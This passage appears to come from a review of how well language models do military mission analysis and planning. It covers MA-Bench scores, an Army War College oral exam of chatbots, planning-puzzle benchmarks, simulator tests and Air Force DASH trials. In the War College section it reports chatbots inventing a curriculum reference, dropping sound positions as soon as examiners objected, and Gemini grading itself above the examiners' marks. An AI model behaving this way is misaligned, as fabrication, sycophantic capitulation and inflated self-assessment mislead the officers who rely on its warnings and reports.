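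One of Claude Opus 5's briefs on Gulf Guardian refers to "willing regional partners". A paragraph in the packet includes a table naming seven governments and what each had offered, such as a patrol ship already in the Caribbean or room for refugees. The brief cites that paragraph three times but doesn't name the governments. Another of the model's briefs on the same crisis names all seven.

The gap in the first brief is hard to catch because everything in the brief is true. To find an omission, a reviewer has to go back to the documents and work out what else the brief should have drawn from them, which is most of the work of mission analysis. An officer who checks a draft sentence by sentence will therefore tend to overrate it.

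### How firm the scores are

The model GPT-5.6 graded all the briefs. It was given the rubric and the brief but not the packet. As a check, four planners with credentials in joint military education graded a sample of 190 items. They split two against two on 26 items. On the other 164, the model agreed with the majority 78 percent of the time. Average agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.43 among the planners and 0.40 between the model and the planners.

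So the model grades about as well as another planner would, but trained planners often disagree about whether a brief contains a given finding, which makes a score of 62 percent less precise than it looks. The score also depends on the grader. On six of the crises, Claude Opus 5's briefs scored 0.57 when GPT-5.6 graded them and 0.65 when Claude Opus 5 did. Claude Opus 5 was lenient towards all the models rather than favouring its own briefs, since its grades for other companies' models rose about as much and the ranking hardly changed.

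The count of "three to five mistakes per brief" is less certain than the finding about omissions, even after the researchers corrected thirteen grading items that were worded the wrong way round. The planners' sample included 22 verdicts on critical mistakes. Taken at face value, the planners found the mistake in 9 percent of these cases and the model found it in 45 percent. Some of the gap may come from confusing instructions, because graders had to mark "pass" when a mistake was present.

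The word limit lowered the scores too. An average rubric has 110 positive items, so a 3,000-word brief has about 27 words for each. Without the limit, Claude Opus 5 rose from third place to first with a score of 0.70, and the average model gained about 0.10. The models could cover more items than they fit into 3,000 words. But longer briefs cover more items partly because they include more of everything, and a commander with twelve hours to issue an order does not want to read 7,000 words. The limit tests whether a model can choose what to leave out, which is part of the staff's job.

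Scale AI has a commercial interest in the results. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that it won a prototype contract for Thunderforge, an AI planning system meant first for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on the company's blog, compare LLMs to "clever junior staffers" and present networks of AI agents as the way forward. In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement on the Defense One website, the company offers to cut "strategic and operational planning time" by 36 percent, but *Media Monitor* gave that figure for mission analysis alone. Because Scale AI sells a system built on top of chatbots, it suits the company that plain chatbots miss two fifths of the benchmark's items. However, the researchers released the packets, the rubrics and every graded brief, so sceptics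 and competitors can check the work.

The twenty models did not include Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Newer models may well do better, since GPT-6 Astra beat the older GPT-5.4 by about 0.12. Using more computing power to write each response is less likely to help. When the researchers raised the reasoning setting of five models from low to high, no score changed by more than 0.08, and GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse at high than at medium.

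### How officers might score

The main limit of MA-Bench is that no human wrote a brief for it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a planning team needs a week or more to write one. Without human scores, 62 percent might be well below, about equal to, or better than what a competent staff achieves.

There are reasons to expect human staffs to score well below 100 percent. The experts who wrote the rubrics drew partly on documents from later stages of planning, such as the orders to subordinate commands. The models never saw these documents, and a staff at this stage wouldn't have them either. A human team would also have only 27 words per item. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) cites an Army finding that commanders routinely leave staff briefings without the knowledge they need. But a staff has advantages too, since it divides the packet among specialists,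 argues about it, and can telephone the headquarters that wrote the order. Testing two or three human teams on Gulf Guardian would tell us more about the claim than testing another twenty models.

An experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College comes closest to this. Fourteen students carried out a mission analysis in the usual way, while two others produced one with AI agents (Weist and Kepley, 2026, *Enhancing Mission Analysis*). The agents used general-purpose OpenAI models on software from Palantir, a defence contractor. The pair took about two hours and the larger group about five. Weist and Kepley rate the AI brief as 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent excluding slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. They found its problem statement and mission statement clearer than the students', but it lacked risk assessments, an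 omission they attribute to gaps in the agents' instructions.

The article doesn't explain who judged equivalence or how. The scale is also lopsided because the students' brief defined 100 percent. The agents could not score above that by finding something important that the students had missed, and they lost no points for anything that both groups missed.

Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, an article in the journal *AI*, scored officers and models against the same list of facts. They removed names, dates and places from ten battle scenarios, so that a Sherman became a "medium tank" and the Germans at Salerno became "Side B". The six officers were two new second lieutenants, two captains with about fifteen years' service, and two colonels with more than thirty. The three models, all from 2025, were OpenAI's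 o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The officers and models answered the same questions about the strengths of each side, opening moves, the reaction to a surprise such as a supply failure, and the reasons for the outcome. Two officers then checked each answer against a list of thirty facts about the battle, without knowing whether a human or a machine had written it.

The researchers graded participants by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. Precision is the share of a participant's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the listed facts that the participant mentions. The best officer, a captain, scored 0.893. Claude scored 0.874, o3 0.865 and DeepSeek 0.806, while the second lieutenants averaged 0.848. A participant who mentions 26 of the 30 facts and makes two false claims scores 0.897, and mentioning one fact fewer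 lowers the score to 0.877, so the best officer's lead over Claude was about one fact per battle. Claude took about a minute for each scenario, and the second lieutenants took around two hours and forty minutes.

This comparison has the fairest grading because it was blind, but it has other problems. Doumanas and colleagues ran each model five times and scored only the fifth run. They say they chose the fifth run in advance, and also that it was consistently the most complete and coherent. Each run started in a fresh session, so there is no obvious reason why the fifth should be better than the first. If it was, the choice gave the models a lucky advantage over the officers. With six officers and no significance tests, a gap of one fact per battle could easily be due to chance.

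The scenarios came from a website for players of games with miniature tanks. Some of the battles never took place, such as a 1977 clash between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. These have no historical record to check answers against, so the thirty facts must come largely from the game's designer. The researchers asked the models to identify each disguised battle, and the models always failed. This is some reassurance that they didn't recognize a real battle such as Salerno, but it means little for a battle that exists only as a game. All nine participants correctly named the winner of all ten battles, so that question was too easy to distinguish between them.

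Claude's results imply that it mentioned about five facts in six. Claude Opus 5, a much newer model, passed 53 percent of the positive items in MA-Bench. The briefing probably explains part of the difference. Each disguised scenario listed both sides' weaknesses, main challenges and general strategy under separate headings, whereas the models in MA-Bench had to find these in the documents. The study therefore shows that some models can reason about a well-organized summary of a battle about as well as experienced officers, although the researchers thought the officers were better at judging terrain and what troops could realistically do. It offers much less evidence about whether a model would produce such a summary itself.

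### An oral examination at the War College

American officers at the US Army War College take an oral examination after their core courses. A panel of faculty members who have not taught the student picks three questions from a list of twelve that the student has already seen. The student speaks for about five minutes on each question, then answers the panel's follow-up questions for another ten. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) put four chatbots through the same examination in February and March 2026 and called the test MilBench. The chatbots answered by voice and had not been given the course materials. Three panels examined each chatbot and graded it on integrating course concepts, strategic thinking and communication.

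All four passed.

| Chatbot | Average grade | Average on a 4.33 scale | Range of category grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A | 3.98 | B+ to A+ |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | B+ | 3.38 | B- to A- |
| Grok 4.2 | B+ | 3.38 | B to A- |
| Gemini 3.1 | B+ | 3.28 | B to A- |

Students need at least a B in every category, so the B- in ChatGPT's range would be a failing grade, though ChatGPT passed on its combined grades.

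Examiners disagreed about how impressive this was. Their comments ranged from "barely passing" to "among the best students I've seen in five years", and six of the eight rated the chatbots average or better compared with graduating students. One examiner gave grades averaging in the A range, then rated the same chatbots below average or failing in a survey. All eight had volunteered and knew they were talking to a machine. Nagl, who co-wrote the article, sat on a panel, and Claude named him as one of the key thinkers behind American counterinsurgency in Iraq. Sessions lasted from 15 minutes to an hour.

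Boyce and colleagues found Claude's lead statistically significant. However, its sixteen grades came from three panels marking the same few conversations in three related categories, so they amount to far fewer than sixteen independent measurements. Claude led with every panel, which is better evidence than the significance test. Doubts about the lead do not affect the more basic finding that experienced faculty passed four commercial chatbots when asked to apply the standard they use for colonels.

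The models showed weaknesses under follow-up questions that their grades don't reflect. ChatGPT often stopped after half a minute, cited a procurement system that the Pentagon no longer uses, and invented a reference to the War College's curriculum. Gemini's answers got worse with each question. All the models tended to back down when an examiner challenged them. Claude replied at once, "Of course. You're right," when told that it had made a planning error. Students sometimes do this too, but a staff officer who drops a sound warning as soon as a general objects is a poor safeguard.

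Boyce and colleagues describe the examination as a measure of whether students adequately grasp strategic frameworks, not whether they can make independent decisions when the consequences are serious. It was not meant to test a plan, and the chatbots did not write one. A colonel who passes has also spent about twenty years in units and headquarters. The examiners can assume that experience in a student but not in a chatbot, so the same grade is weaker evidence of planning ability when a chatbot earns it.

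### Why a model can pass an examination and still leave so much out

Gemini 3.1 averaged a B+ at the War College, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 41 percent of the MA-Bench items correctly. The two tests may have used somewhat different versions of the model, and they gave credit for different things.

In an oral examination, the candidate chooses the material. A chatbot asked how the United States should deter China can draw on any two courses and any historical example that fits, and it loses no marks for leaving out the dozens of other good points it could have made. Mission analysis, however, must include whatever the situation makes relevant. If the order forbids blowing up the bridge, an excellent paragraph about defending rivers does not make up for omitting that ban.

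Examiners also help candidates by asking follow-up questions, which show them where to look. The War College's rubric allows a passing grade to a candidate who brings the material together only "when queried". If a brigade commander asked a chatbot about the ford, it would probably give a sensible answer about the depth of the water, scouts and mines, but a commander who knows to ask has already found the problem. The models in MA-Bench had no questioner, only a list of twelve headings. The list included decision points, and the models still missed most of those items, so telling a model which sections to write is not enough.

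The War College examination draws on deterrence theory, doctrine and recent history, which appear often in the text that LLMs learn from. A packet about an invented crisis, by contrast, is new to the model, and the important sentence may be in the eighth of twelve documents. Communication also counts for a third of the War College grade but is not scored in MA-Bench.

Some omissions should be easy to reduce by running the model several times and merging the results. Claude Opus 5, for example, named the seven governments in one brief but not in another. The graded briefs are public, so anyone could test this by counting how many items three briefs cover together. Relying on the model to judge whether its own brief is complete would be risky because it may overrate its work, though the evidence for this is only one case. When War College examiners asked Gemini to grade itself, it gave itself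 two As and an A-, while they gave it two Bs and a B+.

No model came close to including everything that experts think a mission analysis should contain within the length of a normal brief, so the completeness assumption fails by that standard. The claim about planning requires a model's work to be as complete as a human staff's, and nobody has properly compared the two. The disguised battles and the staff college experiment suggest that the gap may be small when someone has organised the information first, and larger when the work involves maps or nobody has told the software to look for risks.

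### Whether fluent drafts hide the commander's choices

In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026), a Marine planner at the headquarters of US Forces Japan, worries that plans written by LLMs will omit the choice of which objective comes first when there isn't enough for all of them. Denzel argues that campaigns fail because nobody made that choice, and rarely for lack of information. LLMs are good at producing orderly plans in which every objective has its own line of effort and all the lines look equally important. Such a plan seems finished, so a staff may brief it and a commander may approve it before anyone has made the choice.

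A draft for the bridge might say that the brigade "will keep the crossing open for the division while preserving its strength for later operations". If the enemy arrives while a third of the division is still on the far bank, the commander must either risk the brigade to keep the bridge open or leave those troops behind. The draft doesn't tell the battalions which he would choose, even though it contains no error and no officer would object to that sentence.

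Denzel reports from his own experience that staffs accept coherent AI recommendations in place of a decision, but he doesn't say how often this happened or compare them with staffs working without AI. MA-Bench offers some independent support. Its instructions asked for "the decisive decision this operation turns on", yet decision points were still among the weakest parts of the briefs. This shows that models often leave such choices out, but not that good prose keeps readers from noticing, because a clumsily written brief with the same gaps would have scored the same.

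Human staffs also write balanced plans that avoid hard choices, and Denzel admits that the impulse is older than AI. A committee can produce such a plan when every section wants its own line of effort. Whether chatbots make the problem worse depends on how often the slow work of drafting by hand forces officers to notice a conflict, which nobody has measured. Weist and Kepley accept that friction and debate within a human staff might expose such trade-offs. They answer that training and human checking will deal with the risk, but their experiment did not test whether the students noticed a trade-off that the agents had obscured.

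Denzel's own planning in Japan is partly evidence against the more pessimistic reading. His team used Claude and other models to describe what the headquarters was for, which is difficult because the headquarters deals with military readiness, the alliance with Japan and diplomacy all at once. Each draft was tidy but went wrong in a different place, usually by putting one role above another. Because new drafts took almost no effort, the planners could compare many of them and see where each failed. They concluded that the command had three roles that no single scheme could rank, a problem they would have missed with only one draft, and recommended that the commander accept this. Denzel therefore wants staffs to show commanders several AI drafts together with the points where each one fails.

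He also holds that better data and better prompts can't remove the danger, because a commander has to impose priorities that analysis can't discover. He is right about authority, but human planners can't decide for the commander either. A staff can point out that a choice exists and explain the downsides of each option. Models can do some of this, since they passed a third of the MA-Bench items that required inference. So Denzel has a strong argument against approving a chatbot's first draft, but a weaker one for thinking that human drafts handle these choices better. A researcher could test whether they do by giving commanders unlabeled plans for the same problem from human staffs and from chatbots, and asking them to list the decisions that each plan leaves to them.

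## Plans checked by calculation and simulation

Checking whether a column of vehicles can reach a bridge in time is mostly arithmetic and does not take a panel of experts. A program can check each movement in a plan against the roads and the time available, and a simulator can play the plan against an enemy. Computer scientists have tested language models on planning puzzles in this way since 2022. The best models at first failed small block puzzles and now outscore specialised planning software. Tests in military simulations are rarer, and the simulations are far simpler than a campaign. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) attributes the shortage of public evaluations of complete systems to secrecy and commercial restrictions.

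### Why a plan can read well and still be impossible

Suppose the brigade in the river-crossing example sends 120 vehicles to the bridge along a 60-kilometre road, driving at 40 kilometres an hour and 100 metres apart. The first vehicle arrives after 90 minutes. The column is about 12 kilometres long, so the last vehicle arrives about 18 minutes later, at 108 minutes. A draft order might have the column reach the bridge at 90 minutes and let a convoy from the withdrawing division start across from the other side at 95. About 86 of the brigade's vehicles would still be on the road at that point, so the two units would meet on the bridge, even though each line of the order looks sensible by itself.

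A small change to one part of such a plan affects other parts. If the bridge is weak and limits vehicles to 15 kilometres an hour with the same gaps, one crosses every 24 seconds instead of every nine. The column then needs about 48 minutes to cross, which delays everything behind it, including the fuel trucks.

To catch these problems, a planner has to track the state of the operation: where every unit is, what resources it has left, and which roads and bridges are in use at each moment. Each action changes the state and is possible only in some states. Computer scientists call a plan valid if every action is possible at the point where it occurs and the goal is met after the last one. A language model can write an order without tracking the state, and it may leave five minutes between two units because that gap is common in orders, whether or not the bridge is free.

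Maps make this harder, because they show distances and obstacles that the text often leaves out. Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, a study in Dakota State University's repository, adapted Palantir's commercial AI platform to write courses of action for a battalion. The adapted platform showed promise on some scenarios, but it misinterpreted data, gave inconsistent answers and could not produce robust map graphics. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, describe another assistant, which the simulation company CAE tested with Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Given only a general description of a site, it placed the main entrance on the north side, where the map shows water.

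A text predictor may still be able to track a state. *From Tokens to States* (2026) points to Othello and chess models that output only moves but whose internal activations encode the board position. However, a model's answer does not always reflect such information. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small open models to judge whether a proposed answer to a planning question was right. The classifier was correct 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the models' own verdicts. Larger models that wrote out more of their reasoning were better at judging whether an action is possible now and what it changes, but hardly any better at judging whether a situation can be reached at all. In the bridge example, they would be better at judging whether the next truck can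 cross, but hardly any better at judging whether any schedule gets all 120 across before dark.

### The debate about whether language models can plan

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) based the position in their paper's title, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, largely on results from PlanBench, a set of puzzles that some of them had developed. In its best-known puzzle, Blocksworld, a hand moves one block at a time until the blocks form the required stacks. A program replays the moves and rejects the plan if any move is impossible, such as picking up a block that has another on top. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 35 percent of 600 small problems and Claude 3 Opus solved 59 percent. When the researchers gave the objects and actions misleading names but left the problems otherwise unchanged, GPT-4 solved one of the 600 and Claude solved none.

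Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were probably retrieving plans like those in their training text. A planner needs to know what actions exist and what usually comes first, and must also arrange the actions so that they do not interfere with one another. The models had much of this knowledge but little ability to turn it into a workable sequence. A reader can easily miss this weakness when nobody is going to carry out the plan, as in the article's example of wedding plans. Officers at the Army War College faced the same difficulty when the Donovan system's recommendation looked valid but ignored resource limits.

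The models were also poor at checking their own work. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. It did worse when allowed to criticise and revise its answers, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. The article's proposed remedy, LLM-Modulo, is to have the model suggest a plan, have outside programs test it and report the errors, and repeat until the plan passes.

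Later that year, OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, solved 97.8 percent of the small block problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that it solved 52.8 percent when the names were misleading and 23.6 percent of larger problems that need at least 20 moves. Given 100 impossible problems, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54. A conventional planning program solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

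Results from newer models contradict the unqualified claim that language models can't plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new tasks of eight types from an international planning competition and allowed them no tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner. GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231 tasks, so familiar wording explains little of its success.

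Gemini's lead did not extend to the two types of task that the researchers describe as logistics and resource management. It solved 30 of 45 tasks in one and 16 of 45 in the other, while the best conventional planners solved 33 and 34. The models also received the rules and the starting position in a precise formal language, whereas a staff has to find them in a packet of reports. In MA-Bench, models left out a lot when they had to work from such reports.

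*Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, October 2026) tested three of the strongest models, Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, on sliding-tile puzzles without tools. Each model wrote 960 plans for the main set of puzzles, and every plan was legal and reached the goal. The plans became less efficient as the puzzles got longer. For puzzles that need 40 moves, the shortest solution was on average 54 to 63 percent as long as the model's. Such inefficiency would matter more on a road march, where extra moves use up fuel and hours. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the goal in 56 percent of its attempts. Cheng and Ling chose boards that can be solved without ever moving a tile away from its target, so other boards may be harder.

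Agents act step by step, which gives them an extra way to fail. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports a test of 50 tasks written in plain language, with every action checked against hidden formal rules. The best set-up solved 78 percent of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan first. Agents acting through tools solved at most 40 percent, because a single impossible action ended the attempt. They could have planned everything before acting, but they mostly acted without looking at the current state. The models were old, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so current agents probably do better.

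The same agents recognised impossible tasks in under 10 percent of attempts. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found this weakness in tests of twelve models on 4,209 cases, so it may be more persistent. A commander needs his staff to tell him if his brigade cannot get across before dark, and a model that always produces a plan would hide that result.

### Adding time, fuel and shared roads

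Most of these puzzles leave out the quantities and timing that make a road march difficult. *A Temporal Planning Approach for Intelligent Flood Response* (2026) explains that classical planning, the kind in Blocksworld, describes the world only in statements that are true or false and cannot represent quantities of fuel or supplies. Numeric planning adds quantities but treats every action as instantaneous. Only temporal planning covers actions that take time, overlap and have deadlines. The double-booked bridge is a temporal problem, and Corrêa and colleagues did not test models on problems of that kind.

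*Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on everyday tasks in which some steps must wait for others and some can run at the same time. Models working alone produced a correct schedule 96 percent of the time with five actions, but only 5 percent of the time with 100. A schedule counted as correct only if it also finished as early as possible, so some of the failures may have been workable but slow. The two models in this comparison, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, are also fast, cheap ones.

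The same models did much better when they translated the task into a formal description and left the scheduling to a solver, a program that searches for start times satisfying every condition. They still got 83 percent right with 100 actions. In the bridge example, the model would write that the column occupies the bridge for 18 minutes, that the convoy occupies it for some other period, and that the two periods must not overlap. The solver would then move the convoy to minute 108 or later. If the model wrote that the column arrives at minute 90 but left out how long it takes to pass, the solver would return the double-booked schedule as correct.

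Errors of this kind were common with one of the study's two formal languages, an established language for temporal planning. In that language, the models captured only about 10 percent of the links between actions and produced correct schedules about 5 percent of the time. A solver is therefore useful only if the translation is accurate, which somebody also has to check.

Even with the better language, accuracy with the solver on simulated kitchen tasks fell from 98.8 to 46.1 percent when new events changed the task halfway through. It recovered to 84.5 percent when the system updated only the conditions that the events had affected. Military staffs also have to update their plans when conditions change, such as when a road floods.

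### COA-GPT and the StarCraft battle

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested the Army Research Laboratory's experimental planner of the same name in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The planner had to write a legal plan that also won a battle. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective. GPT-4 Turbo received the mission, extracts from doctrine and the exact position of every unit on both sides. It then gave each friendly unit one command, which the unit followed for the whole battle.

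Each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed earned ten points. Each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost subtracted ten. Without human help, the text-only version of COA-GPT outscored the earlier AI agents on average, including one trained on 112,000 simulated battles. With human feedback, the best version scored 3.4 percent below an expert human player. COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the earlier agents did, while the human lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units.

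Goecks and Waytowich suggest that the losses came from COA-GPT giving each unit only one command, while the human and the earlier agents could give new ones throughout the battle. This handicap makes COA-GPT's score more impressive. But the human never wrote a plan, so the experiment compared a plan with live play. The feedback consisted of two prepared instructions, one of which told the model to split the ground force and send both halves towards the enemy artillery, so part of the improvement came from a person's tactics. The 50 runs behind each average came from five plans, each run ten times in a game with little randomness, so they provide much less evidence than 50 independent results.

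Plans with very different losses can also get the same score. A plan that gets ten units across, destroys 14 enemies and loses three earns 210 points, as does one that gets 13 across, destroys 17 and loses nine. A commander who needs the brigade again next week would not consider them equal. *WARBENCH* (2026) warns that aiming only for enemy casualties or captured ground risks repeating the mistakes of attrition warfare.

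### IFPV and an enemy that reacts

In *IFPV* (2026), Huang, Hu and colleagues at Zhengzhou University in China used newer models and a more demanding opponent. In their system, one agent looks for routes, another estimates the likely success, losses and time for each route, and a third writes timed orders for every aircraft. A rule-based program checks the orders and sends errors back for repair. The plans then go into a simulator, in which bombers and fighters try to destroy a command centre behind layers of air defence.

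The team reports that its system succeeded in 86 percent of missions, compared with 72 percent for a single model that writes the plan in one step, a relative gain of 19.4 percent. Average losses fell 41.7 percent, from 2.28 aircraft to 1.33. Both results came from tests against the simplest opponent, "No_Brain". Without the route-finding agent, the system's success rate fell to 65 percent, below that of the single model, so adding agents does not automatically help.

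The more demanding opponent uses a small language model trained to predict where the aircraft will go, and moves its defences accordingly. Against it, IFPV's plans succeeded 61 percent of the time. Working alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 each succeeded about 49 percent of the time, GLM-5 13 percent and Qwen3-Max-Thinking 3 percent. IFPV's agents and checks thus added about 12 percentage points to the best single model's success rate, while the gap between the best and worst single models was nearly 47 points.

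IFPV also includes a small test of how much a reader can tell from a written plan. A language model and human experts each ranked seven plans without running them. The experts' ranking differed from the simulator's only in the order of the top two. The language model ranked one plan fourth because it read reasonably, but the plan finished sixth in the simulator because it led the aircraft into concentrated fire.

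This is encouraging for expert grading, at least for a short air raid, but seven plans are very few. Elsewhere, the paper gives success rates for seven plans numbered the same way, and Plan 7 has the highest rate, 73 percent, even though it came last in all three rankings. If these are the same plans, the simulator's ranking must depend on much more than whether the mission succeeds.

### What winning in a simulator shows

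A plan can look much better or worse depending on the simulated enemy. Huang and colleagues tested plans from several models against three opponents, one of them controlled by the general-purpose model GLM-5.

| Author of the plans and difficulty | Success against No_Brain | Success against GLM-5 | Success against the trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, easy | 59% | 100% | 48% |
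| Gemini 3.1 Pro, difficult | 55% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3, easy | 53% | 53% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3, difficult | 65% | 100% | 53% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, easy | 7% | 67% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, difficult | 4% | 33% | 1% |

The figures against GLM-5 seem to come from only a few runs, so the exact gaps mean little. Still, a test of Gemini's plans against only GLM-5 in the easy setting would have shown a perfect record. COA-GPT's plans faced an even weaker enemy, the game's standard program, which held fixed positions at the crossings, opened fire when units came into range, and flew one aviation unit along a set patrol route. Beating it doesn't show that a plan would work against an enemy who noticed two groups heading for the artillery and moved it.

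Both simulators also removed most of the uncertainty that a staff deals with. The models received the correct positions of enemy units, whereas the brigade at the river has to guess whether the ford is passable. IFPV's map is flat, and each run lasts at most 20 simulated seconds. But its plans had to run unchanged, which is a harder condition than in real operations, where officers adjust their plans. Neither test included the ports, supplies or allies involved in a campaign.

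Despite this simplification, some simulator results are more reliable than others. If a column can't cross in time on a dry road with no enemy present, it won't cross in time under fire, so such a failure is strong evidence against the plan. Losing to a simulated enemy is weaker evidence, because the simulator may have modeled a missile unrealistically or given the opponent too much information. A win is good evidence only that the plan works under the conditions the simulator included.

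In the CAE and Dstl experiment, ten CAE employees without military experience guarded a simulated site for ten minutes at a time, with and without an assistant built on OpenAI models. Most of the assistant's suggestions looked credible to the researchers, but participants resolved about as many threats with it as without it. In the busy condition, with 14 threats, they investigated 67 percent with the assistant and 84 percent without it, and eye tracking showed that they spent about a fifth of their time looking at its window. Price and colleagues note that the task was simple and the interface unrefined, so trained officers with a better display might have benefited. The assistant also lacked the positions of the units, so it couldn't work out which one was closest, and it once offered armed units that did not exist.

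### Whether a chatbot with a solver is still a chatbot

The most reliable results on long schedules come from a model combined with other software, which complicates a claim about general-purpose chatbots. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) paired o1 models with outside checkers, which guaranteed that any plan the combined system released was correct. The o1 models alone offered no such guarantee.

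Whether a chatbot with extra software still counts as general-purpose depends on who supplies the software. Commercial assistants can now write and run code, and one that writes its own short program to schedule the road march is still a general-purpose chatbot. Once engineers have added bridge load limits, fuel consumption for every vehicle and a terrain model, the result is military planning software that includes a chatbot. The difference may not matter to a commander, but it affects what a comparison with a staff shows, because if only the chatbot has a solver, the solver may be the reason its plan was better.

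The feasibility assumption is therefore plausible for a chatbot with the right tools but doubtful otherwise. A solver with correct distances should prevent most of the timing errors that the captains of the 101st Airborne found in their drafts. Air Force trials have counted valid and invalid plans for narrower tasks, but none of the studies described here independently checked movement and supply in a chatbot's campaign plan. Such a check would cost little compared with an exercise. Transport planners could enter the schedules from a chatbot's plan and a staff's plan into the software they already use, then count the loads that arrive late in each.

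A checker covers only the rules and facts that people have entered. Kambhampati and colleagues make this point about simulators, which people also have to write. The staff can easily enter the length of a column, but they have to judge whether a neighbouring government will open its port in the second week, and an entire division's schedule may depend on the answer. They also have to judge whether the river can be forded. If they wrongly enter the ford as impassable, a plan that keeps the reserve 25 kilometres away will still pass every check.

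## Timed trials of software against human planners

In 2025 the US Air Force began DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas in which military crews work on planning problems against the clock, with and without software. It is the most direct published comparison of human and machine planners. The Air Force's 400-fold speed figure comes from DASH, as does a trial in which the best program's plans were valid twice as often as the human crews'. However, the problems were short and tactical, and programmers built the software specially for them.

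### Thousands of options in an hour

The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions. Thirteen belong to battle management, the work of directing forces during a fight, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025). DASH 2, held in July 2025, tested one of the thirteen: choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an already identified target. A single answer might combine weapons on two aircraft with an intelligence aircraft and a data link. Six companies, which the Air Force kept anonymous, and a team of its own programmers had two weeks to build their tools.

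Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in one hour, or around 300 per problem. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance".

Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a member of the team running the experiments, was more reserved. He told reporters that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's plans would not have worked, and Breaking Defense reported that the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that relies on an infrared sensor when the sky is cloudy, an error an officer would notice only if he thought to ask about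 the weather.

Both accounts can be true, because people make mistakes too. But at the same error rate, a tool that generates more options also makes more errors. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team, said that about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid. At that rate, a tool would produce 1,800 invalid options among 6,000, which is more mistakes than a human crew could make in an hour.

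The speed figures also depend on what is counted, and nobody has publicly reconciled them. Going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold gain, or 400-fold per plan. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Ohlund put the gain at sixteen-fold, and one airman recalled that the task had taken his crew about ten minutes without AI.

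### 97 percent against 48

In September 2025, DASH 3 gave crews from the United States, Canada and Britain a larger task. They had to build whole courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, finding new bases for aircraft whose home field was damaged, and protecting a disabled Navy vessel adrift. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account, reports that the software produced plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. The human crews typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

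The 97 percent figure is for the best tool, while the 48 percent figure seems to describe the human crews in general. Picking the best tool after the results are in exaggerates how good it is. Suppose six tools each produce valid plans 85 percent of the time, and judges score 30 plans from each. By luck alone, the best of the six will score about 93 percent on average. Luck of that size can't explain a 49-point gap, but a fair comparison would still be between the best tool and the best crew, or between the average tool and the average crew.

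The crews and the software were also prepared unequally. Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately took the crews outside their normal training and kept them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Crews and software both started from about 20 pages of documents, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, and people often forgot or misremembered what they had read. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form that its program could use. The experiment did not include a crew with an equally well-organised reference table, which might have scored a good deal more than 48 percent.

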